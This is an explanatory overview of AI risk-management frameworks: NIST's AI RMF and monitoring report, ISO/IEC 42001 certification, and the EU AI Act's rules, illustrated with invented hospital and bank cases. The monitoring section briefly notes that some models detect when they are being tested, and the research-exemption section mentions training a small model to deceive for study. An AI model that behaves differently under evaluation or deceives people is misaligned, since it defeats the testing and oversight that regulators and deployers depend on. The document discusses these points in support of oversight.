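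Both decisions may also be sensible if nurses working unaided miss many more patients at the first hospital than at the second. NIST says that managing the risk of a system that assists or replaces people requires this kind of human baseline, but that baselines are hard to standardise because AI systems carry out tasks differently from people.

A less careful hospital could abuse the same freedom. If its nurses began to trust the assistant too much and the estimate rose from four patients to 16, the board could raise the limit from five to 20 and declare the assistant acceptable. No subcategory requires an organisation to set its risk tolerance before it sees the results, and NIST does not define "reasonable".

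The NIST framework comes closest to setting a fixed limit in its guidance on the worst cases. Under this guidance, an organisation should stop developing and deploying a system if severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risks are present, until it can manage the risks sufficiently. However, the organisation itself judges whether these conditions are met.

### Tests before release and monitoring afterwards

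NIST warns that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in real use. It also says that developers and deployers can see different risks in the same system. A developer often does not know how customers will use its model, and a deployer may not realise that its use creates risks the developer never considered. They may also measure different things. The triage software firm might report errors per thousand rankings, while the hospital needs to know how many critical patients its nurses will fail to catch. NIST makes all the organisations involved jointly responsible for deciding whether a system suits its purpose, but does not say who must act if each assumes that another has checked.

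Measure 2.4 and Manage 4.1 call for monitoring once a system is in use. Three years after NIST published the framework, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reported in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that organisations were still far from knowing how to do this. Their report, also known as NIST AI 800-4, draws on 87 papers and on three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. They argue that testing before release is not enough because a model can respond differently to the same input, users behave in ways that testers did not foresee, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

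Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories:

| Category | What an organisation checks |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended |
| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently across its infrastructure |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, and whether its output is clear and of good quality |
| Security | Whether attackers or misusers can exploit it |
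| Compliance | Whether it meets laws, standards and other rules |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether it has wide effects on people's wellbeing |

The categories help explain how the hospital's risk could quadruple unnoticed. Functionality monitoring would show no change, because the assistant still ranks 5% of critical patients too low. The hospital would discover the problem only by monitoring human factors, in this case how often nurses correct a wrong ranking. Human factors made up a larger share of workshop comments than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the subject. The counts reflect what people chose to discuss, so they are weak evidence of how serious each problem is.

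Participants said they lacked trusted standards for monitoring and often did not know what to measure or how to respond when they detected something unusual. A developer may learn how people use its model only if a deployer monitors that use and reports back, and privacy promises to business customers can prevent companies from sharing logs. Some employees use AI through personal accounts, which their employer cannot see.

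The report surveys these problems but does not provide the guidance that participants repeatedly requested. When NIST released it, the agency was still asking how often organisations should monitor and how to combine automated checks with human ones. Later work on incidents found similar gaps. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin on a workshop with more than 400 participants, lists evidence collection, information sharing and clearer responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as areas for future work.

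### Profiles for particular technologies and industries

A profile applies the framework to a particular setting or technology. An organisation can write one for itself by describing how it manages AI risk now and how it wants to manage it, then planning how to close the gap. The hospital's current profile might include a log of nurses' corrections but no measurement of how many errors they miss.

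NIST has also written a profile for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework* dates the profile (NIST AI 600-1) to 26 July 2024 and describes it as a way to identify risks specific to generative AI and choose actions to manage them. The profile lists 12 risks. One is confabulation, in which a model confidently presents false information. Others include help with chemical or biological weapons, leaks of personal data, harmful bias, and problems in how people and AI work together, such as people relying on it too much. The list therefore includes both dangers that frontier researchers worry about and the kind of everyday failure that threatens the hospital's patients.

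A profile for critical infrastructure is at a much earlier stage. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, April 2026) sets out NIST's plan to help infrastructure operators choose risk management practices and tell their suppliers what they need from an AI system. These operators often need systems that behave predictably and shut down safely when something fails. Generative models are poorly suited to providing predictable behavior because their outputs vary. Some of the note's examples place tested safeguards or predictable controllers around the AI, such as a robot with a fail-safe controller that always responds in the same way. NIST's web page *Super intelligence* (2017), last updated on 30 September 2026, still listed the project as a concept note.

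### The revision

In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework. NIST (2026) still listed these removals among its tasks in a March 2026 presentation. NIST says on its website that it is revising the framework, but it had not released a new version by early December 2026, so the 2023 text remains current.

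The instruction most clearly applies to Govern 3, which prioritizes "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" in managing AI risks. It probably also applies to Map 1.2, on the demographic diversity of the people who assess a system's context. None of the 72 subcategories mentions misinformation or climate change, although Measure 2.12 covers the environmental impact of training and running models. The generative AI profile discusses misinformation more, but the instruction does not specify whether NIST must revise that too. It also does not expressly require NIST to drop fairness as a characteristic or to stop recommending tests for bias. NIST could therefore comply with a few deletions or a much broader rewrite.

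A separate executive order of 29 September 2026 directed NIST to use the term "super intelligence". NIST now calls its AI programme the "SI Program", but the framework has kept its name.

### Legal weight and the problem of enforcement

At least two state legislatures have given companies a legal reason to follow NIST's guidance. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives a company a defence against the state's attorney general if it discovered a violation through its own internal review and substantially complied with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. Because the act refers to the latest version, a NIST revision could change what the defence requires. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, as first passed, offered a similar defence to companies that followed the main framework and corrected their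 violations, but the legislature postponed the act before it took effect, and the defence may have changed since. Virginia's governor vetoed that state's bill in 2025, although *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, an online summary, lists Virginia alongside the other two states.

Outside such laws, nobody enforces the framework. NIST does not inspect organisations that adopt it or penalise those that ignore it, and it issues no certificates. By contrast, auditors can certify an organisation against an ISO/IEC standard for managing AI. The NIST framework is also hard to audit. An auditor could confirm that the hospital has an inventory, a written tolerance and test records, but could not use the framework to show that a limit of 20 patients is too high or that a test on 20 critical patients is too small. A company that has applied all 72 subcategories and one that has picked ten can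 both say they follow it. A Texas court deciding whether a company "substantially" complied would face the same difficulty.

The case for flexibility is that no single set of limits could suit a hospital, a bank and a small software firm. NIST intends the framework to add to existing laws and industry rules, which can set stricter limits where regulators know the risks well. A small organisation can begin with a few subcategories, and NIST can update its guidance without new legislation as the technology changes.

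These are good reasons not to set one risk tolerance for everyone, but weaker reasons to leave the procedure so open. NIST could ask organisations to set their tolerance before testing, explain any later change and state which subcategories they have left out. Each organisation would still choose its own limit, but outsiders could tell whether the organisation had kept to it.

Nobody knows how much the framework reduces harm. In 2023, NIST listed the benefits it expected, such as clearer decisions on whether to deploy a system, and left measuring actual improvements to future work. It also warned that using the framework would not by itself give an organisation the right incentives. The framework can help a hospital organise a search for the 16 missed patients, but the hospital can produce much of the same paperwork even if its directors would rather not know about them.

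## The ISO/IEC standards for managing AI in an organisation

An organisation that wants outside confirmation of how it manages AI can ask an auditor to check it against ISO/IEC 42001 (2023). This is a management-system standard, which sets requirements for the policies, responsibilities, procedures and records through which an organisation runs part of its work. The best-known standard of this type is ISO 9001, for quality management.

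IAF's *What is certification* (2021), from an association of the bodies that oversee certifiers, distinguishes certifying a management system from certifying a product. A product certifier verifies that the product itself meets set requirements. If the triage software firm holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an auditor has found the required process in place at the firm, but certification does not require anyone to have tested the assistant and found it safe.

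ISO/IEC 42001 has the same clause structure as ISO 9001 and the information security standard, so a hospital that already has an information security system can extend it to AI. The European standards body CEN adopted ISO/IEC 42001 without changes in March 2026, but the adoption does not make it a harmonised standard under the EU AI Act.

### The requirements in order

The hospital first decides which activities its AI management system will cover. It must consider what it uses AI for, its role (here, using another firm's product), the law, and the needs of "interested parties". That term includes anyone a decision affects, so patients qualify, but the hospital chooses which of their requirements to address through the system. It must also determine whether climate change is a relevant issue, a subject the White House told NIST to remove from its framework. The scope could be a single department,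 according to *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* by the AIQI Consortium, a group that works on AI standards and auditing. The hospital could then certify radiology and leave out the emergency department.

Top management then adopts an AI policy. The policy must suit the organisation's purpose, provide a basis for setting objectives, and commit the organisation to meeting applicable requirements and improving the management system. The policy clause does not require a commitment to prevent harm, though a hospital would presumably add one.

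Before it assesses any risk, the hospital must set criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It then works out how each risk could affect the organisation, individuals and society, estimates its likelihood where possible, and compares the result with the criteria. Setting these criteria is optional under the NIST framework but required for ISO/IEC certification. The hospital still decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. Unlike the largest AI companies' own policies, the ISO/IEC standards don't name any dangerous AI abilities that would require stronger safeguards.

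The method must be able to give "consistent, valid and comparable results" when the hospital repeats it, so an auditor has grounds to object to a test that is too small. Suppose the hospital tries the assistant on 1,000 past arrivals, 20 of them critical, and the true error rate is 5%. About 74% of such tests would find at most one error. Assuming nurses catch 90% of errors, the hospital would then estimate that at most four patients a year stay ranked too low, and the assistant would meet the limit of five. The other 26% would find at least two errors, for an estimate of eight or more, and the assistant would fail. If the hospital ran the test twice on different arrivals, the assistant would pass one test and fail the other about 39% of the time. The clause sets no minimum sample size, so the auditor would have to base the objection on the word "consistent".

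The next step is risk treatment, in which the hospital chooses controls, measures that change or hold down a risk, such as the nurse's check. It compares them with a reference list in an annex to make sure it has not omitted anything necessary, and adds its own where the list falls short. ISO/IEC warn that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect", as happened when the nurses' catch rate fell to 60%.

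The hospital records these choices in a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies including or excluding each one. It might exclude controls for building models because it does not build any. Designated managers must approve the risk treatment plan and accept the residual risk, so someone at the hospital is accountable for the four patients.

A separate impact assessment covers how the assistant could affect individuals, groups and society, including through foreseeable misuse. The hospital might identify effects on patients who speak little of the local language and whose complaints the nurses record badly. It can use these findings when it estimates consequences in the risk assessment.

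Once the assistant is in use, the hospital repeats its assessments, monitors performance and carries out internal audits, using its own staff or outsiders working on its behalf. Top management reviews the results and decides what to change. When an audit reveals a nonconformity (an unmet requirement), the hospital must correct it and deal with the cause. If nurses don't check the assistant's rankings because the screen shows its answer before they have formed their own, reminding them to check would probably not be enough.

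### Guidance on risk and impact, and rules for certifiers

ISO/IEC deliberately left detailed guidance on management processes out of 42001, but other standards supply some of it. ISO/IEC 23894 applies the general risk procedure of ISO 31000 to AI, and an organisation can use it to help assess risks or decide how much risk to take.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), or ISO/IEC 42005, gives guidance on impact assessments. It covers when to do one, who should approve it, and how to set thresholds for sensitive uses. The written assessment describes the system's intended and unintended uses, where and in which languages it is deployed, the people it affects, its benefits and harms, and possible failures and misuse. The standard also includes a template and annexes on using the guidance with ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894.

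An organisation still has to decide how many assessments it needs. *AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (2025), from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, found that some organisations use one assessment for several comparable uses of AI, although it is unclear when uses are comparable. The software firm might assess its assistant once for thirty hospitals and overlook the one hospital where a single nurse covers the desk at night.

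ISO/IEC 42006, also from 2025, is for certification bodies. It adds AI-specific requirements, including on auditors' competence, to the general rules for auditing management systems. Competence matters because an auditor who knows only information security might accept a test on 20 critical patients without seeing the problem. Organisations cannot be certified against 23894 or 42005, because both contain only guidance, not requirements.

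### What an auditor can establish

ISO writes standards but does not certify organisations against them. Independent certification bodies do that, and the organisations they audit normally pay them a fee. Accreditation bodies check the certifiers. For example, the British firm BSI (2024) announced that the Dutch accreditation body had approved it to certify organisations against 42001. ISO advises customers to check whether a certifier is accredited, but adds that accreditation is not compulsory and that a certifier without it may still be reputable.

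The audit has two stages. The auditor first reads the organisation's documents to see whether it is ready, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether people follow the procedures. The organisation has to correct any serious nonconformity before it gets the certificate. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year in between.

At the invented hospital, the records would support some conclusions and leave others open:

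| Record | What the auditor can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Risk criteria | The hospital set a limit of five patients a year | Whether five is too many |
| Risk assessment | It estimated four and compared this with the limit | Whether four is still correct |
| Statement of applicability | It chose the nurse's check and gave reasons | Whether nurses still catch 90% of errors |
| Acceptance of residual risk | A manager with the authority to do so signed | Whether patients would have agreed |
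| Impact assessment | It considered harm to patients | How much that harm counted in the decision |

A good auditor would ask when the hospital last measured the catch rate. If the hospital's own procedure calls for a check every quarter and it has no record of one since spring, the auditor can report a nonconformity. The case is weaker if the hospital never planned to measure the rate, because the auditor must then argue that the hospital's monitoring is inadequate in general. Updates to the model are hard to audit for a similar reason. The AIQI Consortium says no widely adopted standard fully addresses how to keep performance consistent when developers retrain a model.

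The consortium also says that a new company may be able to obtain a certificate before its business is fully operational, if it can show suitable policies and procedures. The auditor would then have few records of real use to sample, so the certificate would mainly be evidence of good preparation.

### What certified companies can claim, and how many there are

A certified firm can say that a named certification body has certified its AI management system against ISO/IEC 42001 within a stated scope. It cannot use ISO's logo or say that ISO certified it. In older guidance on its quality standards, ISO wrote that ISO 9000 "is not a product quality label" and that advertisements should not give the impression that a product is certified. By the same reasoning, the software firm should not call its triage assistant "ISO 42001-certified".

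Some companies claim more than a certificate can support. LiveNews.co.nz's *Among the Giants* (2026) is a press release from Aventra Group, a technology provider that had just been certified in Malaysia. Aventra says its certified framework lets business customers "entirely bypass" supplier reviews that would otherwise take months. A customer could reasonably spend less time asking whether Aventra has an AI policy or a procedure for assessing risk. But the customer would still need to find out how well the software works with its own data and staff, because the auditor had no reason to test that.

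Aventra also says that fewer than 400 organisations worldwide hold the certificate, but it has an interest in making the certificate look rare. ISO's annual survey is a better source, and the 2025 edition covered ISO/IEC 42001 for the first time. *ISO Survey 2025* (2026), from Global ACI, the international authority on accreditation, reports more than 3.28 million valid certificates at the end of 2025 across all the standards it covers. ISO 9001 accounted for 1,611,729 of them, and the standards for environmental management and for health and safety at work for another 1.34 million. The remaining 330,000 or so are for ISO/IEC 42001 and all the other standards combined. The survey leaves out certificates from unaccredited certifiers.

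### Risk to the organisation and risk to people

The main objection to this approach is that harm to an outsider might matter only if the organisation loses money, customers or reputation as a result, because ISO 31000 ties risk to the organisation's own objectives. The publishers' descriptions of 42001 lend this objection some support. ISO mentions managing reputational risks among the standard's uses, and ISO/IEC (2023) list "cost savings and efficiency gains" as a benefit.

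Some invented figures show how much this could matter. The hospital's nurses now catch only 60% of errors, which leaves 16 critical patients a year ranked too low, and four of them suffer serious harm. The software firm expects to pay $200,000 in compensation to one in five of those seriously harmed, an average of $160,000 a year. It could redesign the screen so that nurses rank each patient before they see the assistant's answer. If this cost $250,000 a year, brought the catch rate back to 90% and reduced serious injuries from four a year to one, the firm would save $120,000 a year in compensation. The redesign would still lose the firm $130,000 a year, so a firm that counts only its own money would leave the screen alone. If it also counts the patients, it would be preventing three serious injuries a year at a net cost of about $43,000 each, which most people would consider well worth paying.

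Defenders of 42001 can reply that ISO/IEC anticipated the problem. The standard defines risk as "effect of uncertainty", without "on objectives". The risk assessment must cover consequences for individuals and societies as well as for the organisation, and the impact assessment deals with people outside it. A note also allows organisations to use the definition in Guide 51, which is about injury and damage. Under these rules, the software firm would fail a competent audit if it had considered only its compensation bill, because it would also have to identify and record the injured patients.

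This means that an organisation cannot ignore harm to outsiders, but it does not settle how much weight that harm gets. The organisation's objectives matter again when it identifies its risks, because the clause requires it to look for those that "aid or prevent achieving its AI objectives". It then compares the results with criteria it wrote itself, and its own managers accept any remaining risk. Patients have no say in this, although Habli would give them one. According to ISO/IEC 42005, an organisation can assure affected people that it has "appropriately considered" the impacts. The software firm could consider the three preventable injuries, document them properly and still decide against the redesign.

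The law can narrow this gap, because the AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements. A firm in a country that limits such harm by law would therefore have to build the limit into its management system. Elsewhere, much depends on how the organisation words its risk criteria. A limit of five harmed patients a year makes harm to people decisive, whatever the compensation costs. A firm could instead set a limit in dollars, which would not make that harm decisive, and probably still be certified if it had also assessed the harm to patients. A hospital choosing a supplier should therefore ask to see the supplier's risk criteria, because the certificate does not include them.

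## The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires risk management for the AI systems it classes as high-risk. A large company that breaches the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act also bans a few practices, such as social scoring, requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. It sets no rules for most other AI systems. The high-risk rules do not apply yet, because lawmakers postponed them in July 2026, days before most of them were due to take effect.

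### How a system becomes high-risk

The European Commission's *Article 6*, the Act's provision on classification, sets out two routes to high-risk status. Under the product route, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU product laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent assessment before it goes on sale. These laws cover goods such as lifts, toys and medical devices. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery.

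Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the amendment that postponed the rules, also narrowed this route by redefining "safety component". The term now covers components whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger people or property (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). AI that only makes a lift more convenient or efficient does not count unless its failure could hurt someone. Lawmakers changed the definition because the old one was unclear and could have made too many systems high-risk, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. They also moved machinery to a separate list of products, alongside cars and aircraft, to which the Act's risk management requirements do not apply directly.

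The other route depends on what the system is for. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. These uses include sorting CVs, scoring exams, rating people's creditworthiness and triaging emergency patients, as in the invented hospital. The same general-purpose model can therefore be part of a high-risk system in a bank and an almost unregulated one in a recipe app.

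A system that falls under Annex III is not treated as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and does one of four limited jobs: performing a narrow procedural task, improving finished human work, detecting patterns in past human decisions without replacing human review, or preparing material for an assessment. Software that converts CVs into a standard layout would probably qualify. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name, decides whether the exception applies, but it must register the system and show its reasoning to the authorities on request. The exception does not cover systems that profile people, so a credit-scoring system would almost certainly stay high-risk.

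The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines on classification, with examples, by 2 February 2026. It released a draft for consultation on 19 May, as Duball reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

### Article 9 step by step

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system throughout the life of a high-risk AI system. If a software firm sells a credit-scoring system to a bank, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work.

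The firm starts by identifying the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights" when the bank uses the system as intended, according to the European Commission's *Article 9*. Fundamental rights include protection from discrimination, so a loan model biased against one ethnic group is a risk under Article 9, just as a surgical robot that might cut an artery is. ISO/IEC Guide 51 would not cover the loan model, and NIST treats its bias as a fairness issue, separate from safety.

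The firm may need to know applicants' ethnicity to find such a bias, and EU privacy law strictly protects that information. The amended Act allows a provider to use this kind of data to detect and correct bias if no other data would work. The firm has to limit who can see the data, keep other parties from getting it, and delete it after correcting the bias.

The firm next estimates and evaluates the risks of intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. For example, a loan officer might reject everyone with a low score without opening the file, although the manual calls for a review. The firm must also evaluate any new risks that appear in data from real use. It then chooses measures to address the risks. Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, so a shortage of loan officers at the bank may be outside the firm's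 responsibility.

The measures follow nearly the same order as in Guide 51. The firm must first remove or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", for instance by dropping postcodes if they stand in for ethnicity. For risks it cannot eliminate, it adds controls where appropriate, such as a second review of borderline rejections. It also gives the bank information and, where appropriate, training, taking into account what loan officers are likely to know already.

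The firm has to test the system before it reaches the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". This closes a gap in the NIST framework, which lets an organisation set its risk tolerance after seeing the results. A firm that missed its own threshold could not change the threshold and rely on the old test. But Article 9 does not specify how high the threshold should be or how many cases a test needs. The firm must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

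Finally, the remaining risk from each hazard, and the overall remaining risk, must be "judged to be acceptable". Article 9 does not specify who makes this judgement. In practice the provider makes it first, and for most Annex III uses the provider also checks its own compliance without an outside assessor. An authority can challenge the result later.

### Whether "acceptable" needs a number

The main legal dispute about Article 9 is how to judge whether a remaining risk is acceptable. The Commission's 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks by design "as far as possible". The final text omits that phrase and does not define "acceptable".

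Some legal scholars want to fill the gap with a cost-benefit test. The provider would keep adding safeguards as long as each one prevented more harm than it cost. Some would then weigh the remaining risk against the system's usefulness, as EU law on medical devices explicitly does. They argue that the Act is meant to support innovation as well as protect people, and that a duty to reduce risk regardless of cost would keep useful systems off the market. Others reply that the Act regulates risks and has no provision for weighing them against usefulness. A cost-benefit test also requires a monetary value for each harm, and it is hard to see how to set one for racial discrimination.

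Even if the firm didn't put a monetary value on harm, it would have to decide which number to use. In an invented example, 5,000 people apply to the bank each year, and the firm compares two ethnic groups.

| Per year | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 3,000 | 600 |
| Of these, rejected | 150 (5%) | 90 (15%) |
| Applicants who would default | 1,000 | 400 |
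| Of these, approved | 100 | 18 |
| Defaults among all approved applicants | 100 of 2,950 (3.4%) | 18 of 528 (3.4%) |

The firm could decide before testing that the default rate among approved applicants must not differ between the groups by more than one percentage point. The system would pass easily, but it would fail a similar limit on wrongful rejections, because creditworthy people in the smaller group are three times as likely to be rejected. When two groups differ in the share of people who would repay, an imperfect scoring system cannot equalise all these measures at once. The wrongful rejection rates of 5% and 15% are also harder to measure than default rates, because the bank never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

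Critics of a purely numerical approach worry that providers will choose whichever metric makes their system look best, and that officials with less technical knowledge may hesitate to question a precise figure. One compromise is for the provider to fix several metrics in advance, describe in words the risks it can't measure, and have its directors record why they accepted the trade-off. This record could also protect the provider, because people who know that something went wrong tend to overestimate how predictable it was.

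The compromise fits Article 9 better than either extreme, because Article 9 requires numerical thresholds for tests but a judgement about the remaining risk. An authority can use a threshold to check whether the firm kept to its own limit, but not to establish that a ten-point gap in wrongful rejections is fair. Technical standards probably won't settle that either, because the Commission asked for general standards rather than limits for particular uses. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, an article on proportionality in the Act, concludes that more guidance is needed.

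### What the provider and the deployer must do

Providers have most of the duties, but Article 26 gives deployers several of their own. The two sets of duties connect where a system's design depends on how people use it.

| | Software firm (provider) | Bank (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Runs the Article 9 process | Follows the instructions for use and suspends use if the system may present a serious risk |
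| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can oversee it | Assigns trained, competent staff with the authority to do so |
| Data | Checks training and test data for quality and bias | Makes sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative |
| Records | Writes the technical documentation | Keeps the system's logs for at least six months |
| People affected | Gives the bank the information it needs | Tells applicants that it uses the system in decisions about them |

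Some deployers must also assess an Annex III system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. Article 27 requires this of public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. The bank would describe how and how often it will use the system, who could be affected, what harm they could suffer, how staff will oversee the system, and what it will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain. It would then send the results to the authority. Article 27 does not require the bank to conclude that the risk is acceptable, so the assessment is closer to a disclosure than an approval. Since the amendment, the bank can refer to its data protection assessment for anything that assessment already covers.

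If a deployer such as the bank puts its own name on the scoring system or modifies it substantially, the bank becomes a provider and takes over the provider's duties. The amended Article 25 requires the original firm to help by sharing documentation, explaining known limitations and failures, and giving technical access for testing. A developer can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

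The Act also requires a provider and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on what information and access the supplier will give. The supplier has to give only what the provider needs to comply with the Act. In the hypothetical hospital example, the software firm could use this rule to ask about a model whose training it cannot inspect.

### Monitoring and reporting incidents

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how its system performs after release. Some of this data comes from deployers, who must also monitor the system and pass on relevant information. The provider must write a monitoring plan. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for this plan, only three months before the first high-risk rules apply.

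The provider must report a serious incident to the authority in the country where it occurred. A serious incident is a malfunction or other event that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the harms in the table. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Article 73 also sets deadlines, which run from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

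| What happened | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| A person died | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A provider can file an incomplete report first and add details later. It must then investigate the incident, and it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could hide the cause. If the same company built both the model and the system, it usually reports to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, instead of a national authority. The AI Act requires some providers that already report incidents under other EU laws to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

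These deadlines suit sudden failures better than gradual ones. If a surgical robot injures a patient, the hospital knows that day. But a bank can't detect discrimination from a single rejected loan application, and it might need hundreds of decisions before the gap between 5% and 15% became clear. The 15 days would start only when someone noticed, so a provider that monitors carelessly may have less to report. Careless monitoring would be hard to defend, though, because Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems.

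### Where research ends and deployment begins

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 2* sets out the Act's two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models built and used only for scientific research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or goes into service, whatever its eventual purpose. Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt.

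The credit-scoring firm can therefore train and discard biased models in its laboratory without breaking the Act. Once it sells a model, it must be able to show that it carried out the tests in Article 9 before the sale. If it wants to try the system on real applicants before release, it must follow special rules, including submitting a plan to the authorities and, in most cases, getting the applicants' informed consent.

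The exemption for science is harder to interpret. Pistillo (2025) examines it in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, written for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and other dangerous behaviour. The Act does not define scientific research, but its preamble contrasts it with "product-oriented research". Pistillo borrows a test from EU chemicals law, which treats research as scientific if it takes place in controlled conditions and on a small scale. By this test, training a small model to deceive in order to study deception counts as scientific research, while using AI to make a company's chips run more efficiently counts as product development.

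Pistillo sees problems with both criteria, scale and purpose. Some scientific projects are very large, such as the experiments at CERN, and the EU's data protection law sets no limit on scale. Purpose is also unclear, because a laboratory discovery about how models learn can end up in the next commercial model. *Interoperable Europe's Guidelines implementing AI Act* reports that companies and others have asked the Commission to clarify the research exemptions.

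Pistillo argues that the EU AI Act can cover a system that only a company's own staff use, because the Act's definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system for "own use in the Union". Systems built and used only for science are an exception, and Pistillo acknowledges that whether the Act covers internal use remains an open question. An internal system would still have to meet the conditions in Article 6 to count as high-risk.

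### Harmonised standards

Article 9 sets out what a provider must achieve but gives few details of how to do it. European standards bodies are supposed to supply these details in harmonised standards, which they write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists such a standard, a provider that follows it benefits from a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider may comply in some other way, but then it has to show that its system meets those requirements. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give a provider the presumption of conformity.

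The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, describes how the standards fell behind. The Commission requested them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and then a new one in August 2025. In October 2026 they published the first harmonised standard, which covers quality management, meaning the procedures a provider uses to make sure it complies with the Act. The others, including the one on risk management, were still in development, so providers had no harmonised standard for most of Article 9.

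### The 2026 delay

The amendment set new dates for the high-risk rules. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

| | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The lawmakers' main argument for the delay was that neither the standards nor the national authorities were ready, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The European Commission had heard about such problems in consultations throughout 2025. A firm that complied in August 2026 would have had to guess what the standards would require and perhaps redo the work a year later. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks were among those who wanted more time.

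The first argument against the delay is that it harms the people the rules were meant to protect. The invented bank rejects 90 creditworthy people from the smaller group each year. At the larger group's rate it would reject only 30, so the difference denies loans to 60 people a year, or 80 over the 16-month delay. Laws against discrimination still apply to the bank, but applicants can use them only if they suspect something is wrong, whereas Article 9 would make the bank look for the problem first. The Act also lets the Commission write its own technical specifications when standards are late, so postponement was not the only option.

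The exemption for older systems makes the delay more harmful. A private company's high-risk system that is already on the market when the rules take effect is exempt unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A firm could therefore launch its scoring system in November 2027 and avoid Article 9 for years. It would also have a reason to leave a serious bias unfixed if the fix required a redesign that would bring the system under the Act.

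The lack of standards is a better reason to delay the rules for products than the rules for Annex III uses. Some manufacturers can assess their own products only if they follow harmonised standards or the Commission's specifications, so without either they would have to pay for an outside assessment. Most providers of Annex III systems can assess themselves whether or not standards exist. Yet the amendment postponed the Annex III rules by 16 months and the product rules by 12. A stronger argument for delaying the Annex III rules is that national authorities were unprepared, and some countries would have had nobody to enforce them. The rules will apply from the new dates even if the remaining standards are late again.

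## The EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models

The high-risk rules in the EU AI Act depend on what a system is for. A company that trains a general-purpose model often can't know how it will be used, because thousands of other companies may later build products on it. The Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose models. Every provider must document its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". These duties have applied since August 2025, and the 2026 amendment did not postpone them.

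### Why the rules follow capability

The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through products built on a model. Someone could use a model to break into a power company's network without using a product on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so rules based on use alone could fail to cover that danger.

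This is the upstream approach to safety, and it is open to Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that a model alone rarely determines how much harm occurs. The EU's guidance for these providers partly addresses the objection. A provider must consider, as far as it can foresee them, the software around the model and the computing power available when the model runs. The number of users and the balance between attackers and defenders also count as possible sources of risk. The invented hospital's problem would probably still fall outside these rules, even if thousands of hospitals shared it, because nurses' over-trust in a triage tool has little to do with the most advanced capabilities.

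### Which models count

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb estimates this number as six times the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) times the tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the estimate is just below the threshold:

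6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24

With twice as many parameters, the model would be well above it, at 1.8 × 10^25.

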